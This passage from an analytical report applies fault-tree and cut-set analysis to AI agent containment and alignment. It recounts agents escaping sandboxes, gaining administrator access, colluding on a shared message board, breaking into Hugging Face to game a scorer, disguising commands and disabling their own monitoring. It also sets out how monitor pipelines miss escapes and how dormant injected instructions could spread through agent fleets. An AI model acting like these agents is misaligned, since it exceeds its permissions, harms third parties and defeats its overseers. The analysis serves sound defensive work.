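Meta reported a similar case, and Irregular called it the same issue. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during an Irregular test in May. The same error is a plausible cause of Google's incident because the contractor was the same, but this is not established, since a firm can run several environments with different faults. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI also had incidents involving Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute, which OpenAI said were separate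 from the Hugging Face attack.

For the top event "sealed tests at several developers are open to the internet", an error in the contractor's setup is a first-order cut set. The developers compete with each other, train different models and employ different security staff, but none of this makes their failures independent if they all send their models to the same faulty environment. Anthropic's account also suggests that calling this the contractor's error is too simple, because the misunderstanding was on both sides. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

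Hiring more contractors would not necessarily help. The table uses invented numbers, with three developers and a 1 percent chance that any given contractor leaves its environment open. In the last column, each developer also runs its own test of the connection and misses an open one 10 percent of the time.

| Top event | One shared contractor | Three separate contractors | One shared contractor, with a check by each developer |
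|---|---|---|---|
| At least one developer's tests are open | 1% | 3% | 0.27% |
| All three developers' tests are open | 1% | 0.0001% | 0.001% |

Separate contractors make a simultaneous failure very unlikely, but they triple the chance that somebody's tests are open, because any of three firms can make a mistake. One open test was enough to harm three organizations, so the first row matters more here. Checks by the developers improve both rows by making the contractor's error one member of a second-order cut set, provided that each developer tests the connection instead of taking the contractor's word for it.

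### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. The restrictions on their environment worked at the start. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that the agents had no direct internet access. Their only permitted route to the internet was an internal server that fetched packages from outside, which they needed to install software.

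OpenAI also meant the agents to work in isolation from each other, but many of them used the same package server with the same login. The server therefore had to keep the agents separate both from the internet and from one another, much as one engine drove both pumps in the fire-water system.

The agents began misusing the server well before July:

- In May, agents left notes for each other on the server, and by May 26 some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed at about that time.
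- On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that they did not need to stop it.
- On July 5, after the agents' activity had made the server unavailable, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, closed the flaws it knew about, and resumed cyber tests on July 7.
- On July 8, agents reached the internet again through a flaw that nobody had known about. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face.

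Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes this history as several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It says its incident response leaders did not understand the significance of the agents' messages while handling the outage.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside account of what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched had used an improvised message board on the package server, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging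 Face. The investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say it withheld nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes.

Impossible tasks seem to have prompted much of this behavior. OpenAI reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. When agents could not succeed honestly, they looked for a way to cheat. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the answer to any task, but they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for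 solutions.

The investigators believe OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents feared, so an agent could have submitted the answer it had worked out and passed. The agents' belief in the check discouraged a simple form of cheating inside the test and gave them a reason to attempt something much more damaging outside it. This is another way a layer can backfire, though not one Sagan had in mind.

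### Which safeguards were on

The table combines OpenAI's account with the outside evidence.

| Safeguard | State during the July tests | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity classifiers | Switched off | Could not act |
| The models' refusals | Reduced for the test | Agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined it |
| Monitors for misaligned behavior | Not running | Could not act |
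| Block on direct internet access | On | Held, but agents went around it through the package server |
| Separation between agents | On | Failed through the same server |
| Security alerts at OpenAI | On | Sounded before and after the attack, but did not lead staff to stop it |
| Hugging Face's access controls | On | Failed |
| Hugging Face's detection | On | Worked after the agents were inside |

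The security alerts show why an analyst should split monitoring into detection and response. Monitoring fails if no alarm sounds OR if nobody stops the activity after one does. OpenAI's tools raised alarms on June 27 and July 5, and people reacted, but the tests continued or soon resumed. A more sensitive detector would not have fixed this. OpenAI finally stopped the tests after an alarm on July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Agents' activity on OpenAI's own infrastructure had set off that alarm.

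Hugging Face deserves some credit. It caught and contained the intrusion without knowing who was responsible, and disclosed it on July 16, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By then, OpenAI says, agents had run code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13, Dubach writes, but many of their runs had already ended on July 12 for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not determine. It is therefore unclear how much further the attack would have gone if the agents had kept running.

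OpenAI later tested some of the missing layers. With the system prompt and supporting software that customers get, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside their task fell more than a hundredfold. The system that normally reviews an agent's riskier actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each case OpenAI examined. These tests are preliminary and were run by the company responsible, but they suggest that the layers would have helped. But a hundredfold reduction in 700 attackers would still leave about seven, and a single agent can post a stolen password where the others can read it.

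### Several failures with one source

The attack seemed to require many failures. The package server had to have an unknown flaw, the agents had to find a way to communicate, OpenAI had to let the tests continue, and Hugging Face's systems had to have weaknesses too. Multiplying a small probability for each would make the attack look almost impossible.

But these failures were not independent, because one system of agents was searching for each opening in turn. When OpenAI repaired the package server, it closed the flaws the agents had been using, but capable agents could still reach the server and were still looking for an opening. The rebuilt server came online early on July 6, and the first few attempts to reach outside addresses failed. Less than 47 hours after the rebuild, agents were on the internet again.

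Communication made the agents' search much more powerful. Suppose three barriers stand in a row, and any one agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way past each. These odds are invented, but the number of agents comes from METR.

| How the agents work | Chance of getting past all three barriers |
|---|---|
| One agent alone | 1 in a billion |
| 1,200 agents, each alone | About 1 in 830,000 |
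| 1,200 agents that share what they find | About 1 in 3 |

An isolated agent has to get past all three barriers itself, while a group that shares its discoveries needs only one agent to find a way past each. With 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70 percent per barrier. This assumes that a method found by one agent works for all of them, which was often true in July. For example, one agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face login credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board for others to use. Wijk and colleagues also describe agents that risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that might help the group.

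In this example, preventing communication between agents reduces the risk by a factor of nearly 300,000. This separation was therefore one of the most valuable safeguards in the environment, but OpenAI had placed it on the same server as the route to the internet.

OpenAI recommends multiple independent controls, reasoning that a group of agents would have to defeat all of them simultaneously. The July events don't quite support the claim that the defeats must be simultaneous, because the agents got past controls one at a time over several days and kept what they had gained. On July 19, agents using another internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the package server. An independent layer still helps against agents like these, since they have to find another opening, but it helps much more if the defender notices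 the first failure and removes what the agents have gained before they find that opening.

The two incidents led to the same harm in different ways. In Irregular's environment, no agent had to defeat the isolation, and a simple check beforehand would have been enough to get it restored. OpenAI's environment did block direct internet access, so checking for that would not have revealed the exposure, and its agents tested the environment harder than its staff had.

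### Changes to isolation and monitoring

Anthropic promised to expand its continuous monitoring of test transcripts, improve its tools for investigating them, and check its contractors more rigorously. The monitoring adds a layer that was missing during the tests, and the contractor checks strengthen the isolation.

OpenAI made more changes, partly because it had more to repair. In July, it removed the package server from its research environments. In August, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release, as it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. The table lists the main changes and how each affects the cut set.

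| OpenAI's change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Package server removed, outside connections restricted | Strengthens isolation by closing known openings |
| Virtual machines around the agents' code | Strengthens isolation |
| Separate network controls for the sandbox and the larger computer cluster | Adds a second barrier, if one flaw cannot defeat both |
| Behavior monitors on frontier training and tests | Adds a layer that was switched off in July |
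| Staff expected to pause a run if they cannot dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes | Strengthens the response to an alarm |
| More training against unauthorized actions | Strengthens the model's own restraint |

The monitors are the clearest addition. They add an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models they monitor, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

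In September, a model in training exploited a configuration error and reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to seal. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that this time the monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days. Isolation had failed again, but the failure did not complete a cut set for an attack because monitoring was now running as another layer. One success is limited evidence that the monitoring is reliable, but it is better evidence than a list of planned controls.

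OpenAI also replayed the agents' recorded behavior from July to its new monitors. In the replay, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. Diario TI's *OpenAI* notes that nobody has published an independent validation of this result. The replay also favors the monitors, because OpenAI built them after learning what the July agents had done, and recorded agents cannot change their behavior to avoid being caught.

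### Four stages of monitoring

The parts of OpenAI's monitoring system, which it calls layers, don't back each other up the way classifiers and refusal training can. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* describes the sequence. Probes read the model's internal activity and flag anything suspicious. An AI reviewer then examines the agent's recent reasoning and actions. If the reviewer flags them, an AI investigator studies the case more closely. In sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

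A dangerous action reaches the next stage only if the current stage flags it. For the top event "no person hears about the escape", a miss by the reviewer is therefore a first-order cut set, however good the investigator is. If three stages in a row each recognize 95 percent of real cases, the sequence recognizes only 0.95³, or about 86 percent. The later stages are useful because they save computing and reduce false alarms, which staff may start to ignore if they receive too many, but each added stage makes a missed escape more likely.

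OpenAI has reduced this weakness at the first stage. It sends the reviewer a random 5 percent of the activity that the probes do not flag, and the most sensitive kinds of work, including frontier reinforcement learning, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. Attacks involving many agents also give the monitors more chances to catch one. A reviewer that misses one agent in seven is unlikely to miss all of 700, unless it misses them for the same reason. Yang's experiments with AI judges suggest that such shared misses are common.

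Records that the agents cannot influence are the best protection against a shared miss. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined, an agent had disguised at least one command as a different one, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. If agents did alter those logs, every stage that relied on the transcript would have the same error, but the comparison with network records might reveal it. OpenAI's separate network alerts can also reach a person without depending on the AI reviewer.

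The monitors must also stay on. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (The Pulse of NH, 2026) reports two cases from October in which agents doing routine coding work weakened internal monitoring. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to test its safeguards for three weeks, and they found several weaknesses, according to РБК-Украина's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри*.

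### Safety cases for training

On September 29, OpenAI proposed guidelines for reinforcement learning, built around alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out the main points:

- **Alignment training.** Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, clean up faulty tasks, and penalize attempts to hack the test environment.
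- **Containment.** Developers should use models from their own training runs to attack the sandbox and every service that a model could touch, then close the gaps they find.
- **Monitoring.** A live system should detect misaligned actions, alert a person on call, and automatically pause the run before harm occurs.

The proposal addresses the July failures fairly directly. Cleaning up tasks would reduce the number of impossible ones that push agents toward cheating. Testing every reachable service would include a package server, and an automatic pause would not depend on a tired employee deciding whether a strange alert is serious. Cleaning up tasks also matters for containment, because OpenAI found that its training had rewarded some of the July model's earlier attempts to get around restrictions, and a model that has learned to probe its surroundings will test the sandbox more often.

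The three parts overlap less than the stages of monitoring do, but they still share some causes of failure. Monitors rely heavily on the reasoning a model writes as it works. If training teaches a model to hide that reasoning, the developer may miss both a failure of alignment training and an escape in progress. OpenAI recommends that automated graders not see the model's reasoning, so that training gives it less incentive to disguise what it is doing. Another recommendation is to keep transcripts in storage that nobody can edit, but a command that an agent disguised before it was recorded would be stored in its disguised form.

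OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The September guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, while the attack on Hugging Face happened during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, goes further, stating that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and teams of its strongest models continually try to escape or to contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

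That last practice addresses one of the main problems in July, which was that the agents searched the environment more thoroughly than the people responsible for it did. But its results can go out of date quickly, because a sandbox that contains this month's strongest model may not contain the next one. A safety case needs to state which model's attacks the containment has survived, much as RAND's security levels are defined by which attackers a developer could stop.

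The company has since suggested making such evidence a condition of further progress. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a proposal by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability limit. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this. The criteria for the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. Monitoring was the layer that caught the September escape, so a developer that relies on it may need stronger isolation for each new model even if the monitors have worked so far.

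## Shared failures found on paper: alignment techniques and agent fleets

In the 2026 test environments, developers learned what their safeguards had in common only after agents had broken into other organizations' systems. Analysts can also look for shared failures on paper in advance, but many proposals skip this step. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) calls a model's alignment training a single point of failure and recommends adding filters, a sandbox, monitoring and human approval. It then asserts that "Each layer operates independently", although filters and monitors may share a model or a server. Two other papers examine what safeguards share. One compares techniques for training AI systems to behave safely, and the other traces how malicious instructions could lie dormant in a large fleet of agents.

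### Seven alignment techniques and seven failure modes

Leonard Dung of Ruhr University Bochum and Florian Mai of the University of Bonn first released *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* in October 2025. They compare one technique that fails with probability 0.01 to ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the ten fail independently, the probability that all of them fail is one in 10 billion. If they always fail together, that probability is 0.1, which is ten times the risk of the single technique.

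Dung and Mai then compare seven techniques.

| Technique | How it works |
|---|---|
| RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) | People rate a model's answers, and training favors the kinds they rate highly |
| RLAIF (the same with AI feedback) | Another AI does the rating, following written principles |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, which should end up better than its supervisor |
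| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, and training rewards the winner |
| Representation engineering | Developers find the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits a hard task among weaker AIs, developers train a new AI on the combined work, and the cycle repeats |
| Scientist AI | The AI explains and predicts but has no goals to pursue |

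They define a failure mode as a condition that gives a technique a non-negligible chance of failing. The next table rearranges their results to show which techniques withstand each failure mode.

| Failure mode | Condition | Techniques that withstand it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tax | Developers cannot or will not accept the cost of a safe system, such as lower performance | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | Debate |
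| Capability | AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Representation engineering, iterated amplification | Scientist AI |
| Deception | Models begin early in training to pretend that they are aligned | Debate, iterated amplification, Scientist AI | |
| Collusion | AI systems cooperate to undermine safeguards | RLHF, representation engineering, iterated amplification | Scientist AI |
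| Emergent misalignment | Narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas | Representation engineering, iterated amplification, Scientist AI | |
| Evaluation | Checking work is not much easier than doing it | Representation engineering, iterated amplification, Scientist AI | |
| Generalization | Good behavior in training does not carry over to new situations | Scientist AI | |

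### The cut sets in the table

A combination of failure modes is a cut set if no technique withstands all of them. No single failure mode defeats all seven techniques, so there is no first-order cut set, but poor generalization defeats every technique except Scientist AI. Developers who won't accept the safety tax won't use Scientist AI, so the smallest cut set is {safety tax, generalization}. The seven techniques therefore have a nominal order of seven and an actual order of two.

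If the techniques marked "unclear" hold, that is the only pair. The other four minimal cut sets have three members: safety tax, deception, and one of capability, collusion, emergent misalignment or evaluation. If the unclear ones fail, there are four pairs:

- safety tax and generalization;
- capability and generalization;
- collusion and generalization;
- safety tax and deception.

In places, the paper's text gives a more pessimistic assessment than its table. According to the text, iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, and capability is a failure mode for Scientist AI. Including these failure modes adds the pair {capability, deception}, but the order stays at two because representation engineering and Scientist AI have no failure mode in common on any of these readings.

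Developers don't use all seven techniques, however. The table below adds them in steps.

| Techniques in use | First-order cut sets |
|---|---|
| RLHF | Capability, deception, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalization |
| RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong | The same five |
| Those three and representation engineering | Deception, generalization |
| Those four and debate | Generalization |
| Those five and Scientist AI | None |

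Adding RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization to RLHF does not remove any first-order cut sets, because both are vulnerable to everything that RLHF is vulnerable to. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to a shared method of training a model on a large body of text and then adjusting it with examples and feedback. They recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering. Together, these two techniques avoid every failure mode in their table except generalization, which would defeat both.

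Even the pair {safety tax, generalization} may provide no redundancy in practice. Dung and Mai expect private developers to avoid Scientist AI because a less capable system would put them behind their competitors. If so, the safety tax condition already holds, and generalization is a single point of failure. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could accept the tax instead. *AI Safety* (2026) describes another possible use, in which a version of Scientist AI supervises a different AI system and forecasts the consequences of that system's actions. A developer could then keep its main model, which might lower the tax. But Dung and Mai consider collusion an open question in this arrangement.

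### How much weight the table can bear

Dung and Mai claim that techniques are vulnerable to a failure mode, not that it is certain to defeat them. Suppose poor generalization gives each of the six vulnerable techniques a 30 percent chance of failing. All six would fail together 0.07 percent of the time if the failures are otherwise independent, and 30 percent of the time if they always coincide. The table doesn't distinguish between these cases, so it shows where a common cause might exist but not how strong it is.

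The seven techniques may also be impossible to combine. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model learns its abilities and its alignment together, whereas RLHF and similar techniques adjust a model that already has most of its abilities. Scientist AI requires a new design. Dung and Mai suggest keeping some techniques in reserve in case a problem such as resistance to shutdown appears. A reserve technique doesn't raise the cut-set order in the same way as one already in use, because the developer has to notice the problem in time to switch.

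The entries are judgments by two researchers, who call their analysis highly exploratory. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that human reviewers share systematic biases, so errors in their assessments of different research papers are correlated. Errors in the 49 entries in this table could be correlated too. For example, a single mistaken belief about what representation engineering can detect might change several of them. Experiments like Alotaibi and Ahmed's on jailbreak defenses avoid this problem, but they can only test techniques that somebody has built.

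The table also leaves out monitoring, safety testing and other controls outside training, which could raise the order for a complete system. But those controls can fail too. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that even mathematical guarantees depend on an accurate model of the world and on the chosen definition of safety. A guardrail and a verifier that relied on the same faulty definition could both approve the same dangerous action.

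### When an adversary chooses the failures

An intelligent adversary, such as a saboteur at a reactor, can deliberately cause otherwise unrelated failures at the same time. A very capable AI might study its safeguards and wait until it could defeat all of them.

The July attack on Hugging Face showed that this is a serious objection to the arithmetic. The cut sets are less affected, because they list which combinations of failures are enough to make the system fail, regardless of who causes them. An analyst facing an adversary can keep the list and ask which of those combinations the adversary could cause.

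A deceptive model could cause some of these failures itself. It would have a reason to collude with other models, so deception could also cause collusion. That would reduce {safety tax, deception, collusion} from three separate events to two, and if developers already refuse to accept the safety tax, only deception still has to occur. Somebody able to retrain a model could also cause emergent misalignment on purpose. A model has less influence over whether checking work is easier than doing it, but it could still put its sabotage where checking is hardest.

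Some of the failure modes also overlap. A model that behaves well in training and differently afterward could be both deceptive and generalizing poorly. If deception always caused poor generalization, {safety tax, deception} would be a complete cut set on its own. Dung and Mai would reply that a successful debate exposes a deceptive model before it generalizes poorly, but they acknowledge that nobody has demonstrated debate in a highly capable general system.

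The rest of the method is more useful for finding weaknesses than for proving safety. If RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization all fail under the same condition, that condition is a weakness with or without an adversary. Even if a table shows no shared failure between two techniques, an adversary may still find one, or may cause two separate failures one after the other.

### Dormant instructions in a fleet of agents

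In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (August 2026), Satoshi Matsuoka of the RIKEN Center for Computational Science analyzes how an adversary could turn many AI agents against their owners at once. He calls the scenario "Order 66", after the command in *Star Wars* that activates hidden implants in an army.

In his example, a company runs the same agent on its laptops and servers, and a popular add-on or a shared memory contains a hidden rule. The rule is to pass on any message containing a particular combination of ideas and delete everything the agent can reach, including backups. The agents work normally for months, until an ordinary-looking email activates the rule. The top event is destruction that lasts or spreads across the fleet, and it requires six conditions.

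| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| I (implant) | A malicious rule is present in the model, its memory or the software around it |
| D (dormancy) | The rule stays in place, inactive, until the attacker needs it |
| T (trigger) | Something the agent reads activates the rule |
| A (authority) | The software around the model lets the agent carry out the action |
| W (writable targets) | The action can change or delete something important |
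| U (unbounded damage) | Detection, containment and recovery fail to limit the harm |

The attack must also reach enough agents. There are four kinds of reach in the model. R_I means that a widely used model or add-on arrives with the rule already in it, and R_S means that the rule gets into many agents after release, for example through shared memory. R_T means that the trigger reaches many agents, and R_P means that compromised agents pass the attack to others. With C standing for all six conditions together, the tree reads

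C·R_I·R_T + C·R_S·R_T + C·R_P

The first two routes need one step to plant the rule and another to trigger it. The third spreads itself like a computer worm, so it needs neither a contaminated release nor a mass broadcast.

### From Matsuoka's blocking sets to cut sets

Matsuoka's eight "minimal cut sets" are blocking sets. Six consist of one common condition each, and the other two are {R_T, R_P} and {R_I, R_S, R_P}. Stopping broadcasts of the trigger closes the first two routes but leaves the worm route open, so both larger sets include R_P.

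The harm occurs only if no blocking set holds, so an analyst converts blocking sets into cut sets of failures by taking at least one member from each. Six of the blocking sets have only one member, so every cut set must include I, D, T, A, W and U. Adding R_P alone breaks both remaining sets. Without R_P, the attacker needs R_T to break the first and either R_I or R_S to break the second.

| Route | Minimal cut set | Order |
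|---|---|---|
| Agent-to-agent spread | {I, D, T, A, W, U, R_P} | 7 |
| Contaminated release | {I, D, T, A, W, U, R_I, R_T} | 8 |
| Planting after release | {I, D, T, A, W, U, R_S, R_T} | 8 |

These are the same three combinations as in the formula, which confirms the conversion.

### Testing the order of seven

If seven independent conditions each had a probability of 0.1, the probability of all seven occurring together would be one in ten million. Matsuoka warns against this calculation because his formula lists the conditions the attack requires without treating them as independent. Several of these conditions are normal features of a useful agent. People give agents tools to act on important files (A and W), and agents keep memories and settings between sessions, which contributes to D.

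One credential can also satisfy several conditions. Suppose every agent runs with an administrator credential, K, that lets it change live data and delete the backups. K then satisfies A and W, and probably U, because the owner would have no backups left to restore. The table shows how the agent-to-agent route changes with each added assumption.

| Assumption | Smallest cut set | Order |
|---|---|---|
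| Every condition needs a separate event | {I, D, T, A, W, U, R_P} | 7 |
| One credential supplies authority, targets and access to backups | {I, D, T, K, R_P} | 5 |
| Agents normally hold that credential and keep persistent memory | {I, T, R_P} | 3 |
| One message plants the rule, triggers it and spreads it | {message} | 1 |

The last row has some experimental support. In a study that Matsuoka summarizes, Zhang and colleagues attacked an isolated installation of OpenClaw, a widely available agent framework. A single message got an agent to store the attacker's instructions in its startup settings, carry them out after a restart and send them to other agents. The complete sequence succeeded in 63 percent of 2,250 trials. If it had consisted of four independent steps (I, D, T and R_P), each would have had to succeed about 89 percent of the time. The experiment shows that one cause can produce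 much of the cut set, although it did not test destruction across a real fleet, and a message that plants and activates a rule in one pass hardly needs dormancy.

In July 2025, an attacker used an over-privileged credential on the developer's side to add an instruction to the official version of Amazon Q, a coding assistant. The instruction directed the agent to delete local files and cloud resources. Amazon's normal release process then distributed it, so a single credential was enough both to insert the instruction and to get it to users. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud division, the malicious code did not run because it contained a syntax error, which means the attacker's mistake prevented the damage rather than any safeguard.

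The same formula also describes very different deployments. In a chat-only model with no tools or credentials, A and W never occur, so the attack cannot happen. In a fleet with shared memory, broad tools and common credentials, Matsuoka finds all three routes open. The formula gives an order of seven in both cases, so an analyst has to check which conditions already hold before reporting the number.

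Other attacks fall outside the tree. A malicious document can hijack an agent immediately, without a dormant rule, so I and D are unnecessary. Ordinary malware can destroy files without using an AI model. A broader top event, such as destruction across the fleet from any cause, could therefore have shorter cut sets. Narrowing the top event to a single agent deleting important files also shortens them, because U and the reach conditions are no longer needed, which leaves {I, D, T, A, W}.

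Matsuoka found no public case of the complete attack up to August 5, 2026, although most of its parts had been demonstrated in research or real incidents. One reason may be the number of conditions that an attacker has to make work in the same system. But the absence of a case is less reassuring for fleets that companies have only recently begun to build.

### Spread between groups of agents

Even the single condition R_P can be misleading if a developer tests each kind of agent separately. Matsuoka gives an example, with invented numbers, of a group of networked agents and a group of more isolated agents that still read some of the networked agents' work.

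| Source of infection | New networked agents infected | New isolated agents infected |
|---|---|---|
| One networked agent | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| One isolated agent | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Within each group, an infected agent produces fewer than one new infection on average, so an outbreak confined to either group would die out, but the two groups together can sustain one. An infected networked agent directly infects an average of 0.75 other networked agents and 0.40 isolated agents. Each of those isolated infections leads on average to one new infection back in the networked group, counting further spread among isolated agents. Each infected networked agent therefore leads to 0.75 + 0.40 = 1.15 new networked infections, which is above one, so the outbreak can grow. Testing each group separately would have found no self-sustaining spread, although R_P was possible in the combined fleet.

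Using different models in the two groups would help against a rule hidden in one model's weights, but shared memory could still carry a rule to both groups. Models from different companies may also make the same mistakes. Ghanem reports that when Nogueira and colleagues combined five AI-written programs by majority vote, reliability improved by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

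### Authorization and recovery as the only defense

Matsuoka prefers to prevent A and U. Preventing I, D or T requires somebody to recognize a hidden rule or a disguised trigger, which may look like ordinary text. Checking authorization is simpler, because a program that runs outside the model, and that the agent cannot alter, only has to check whether this agent may perform this action on this target and refuse if it may not. To prevent U, the owner keeps backups that no agent can reach, with at least one copy offline or under separate administration.

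Experiments support putting controls outside the model. In the OpenClaw study, the most specific written warning to the agent lowered the attack's success rate only from 65 to 37 percent, while an isolated sandbox reduced completions of the full infection chain to zero. But none of the 82 readable public configurations had the sandbox turned on. A control that is a good blocking set in a design can therefore have no effect in practice.

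If a company relies only on authorization and assumes that everything else may fail, {A} becomes a first-order cut set. The check has to cover every tool, background process and change of settings, since a single unchecked path is enough to get around it. It also has to account for the effects of what it permits, because an agent with permission to tidy old files might delete something valuable without breaking any rule. Strict authorization also makes agents less useful. CaMeL, a research system that enforces such limits, completed 67 percent of the tasks in a test of AI agents. Staff whose work is blocked by a control may grant broad exceptions, which would apply to harmful actions too.

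Recovery has different gaps. A backup can restore deleted files but cannot take back stolen ones, so recovery is no defense if the top event is a leak of private data. The backup may also contain the dormant rule, and restoring it would then restart the attack. If recovery is the only defense, a contaminated backup is therefore a single point of failure. Matsuoka recommends rebuilding an agent's memory from records whose origin is known and stopping other agents from reinfecting it.

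If the two controls are separate, using both produces a second-order cut set, {A, U}. Suppose that all the other conditions already hold, and that over a year authorization fails with probability 0.01 and recovery with probability 0.05 (both invented figures). The chance that both fail is 0.0005. If the same administrator account controls both, and there is a 0.002 chance that an attacker has access to it, the chance that both fail rises to about 0.0025, five times as high. The offline copy helps because an attacker cannot delete it with that account.

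Matsuoka's design for a hardened fleet blocks each route in at least two places, so it does not depend on one perfect control. He also proposes testing his blocking sets by making one control absolute, for example by removing every path to the internet, and then letting capable models try to regain the missing ability by combining the tools they still have. If a model succeeded, that would show the control was not a blocking set.
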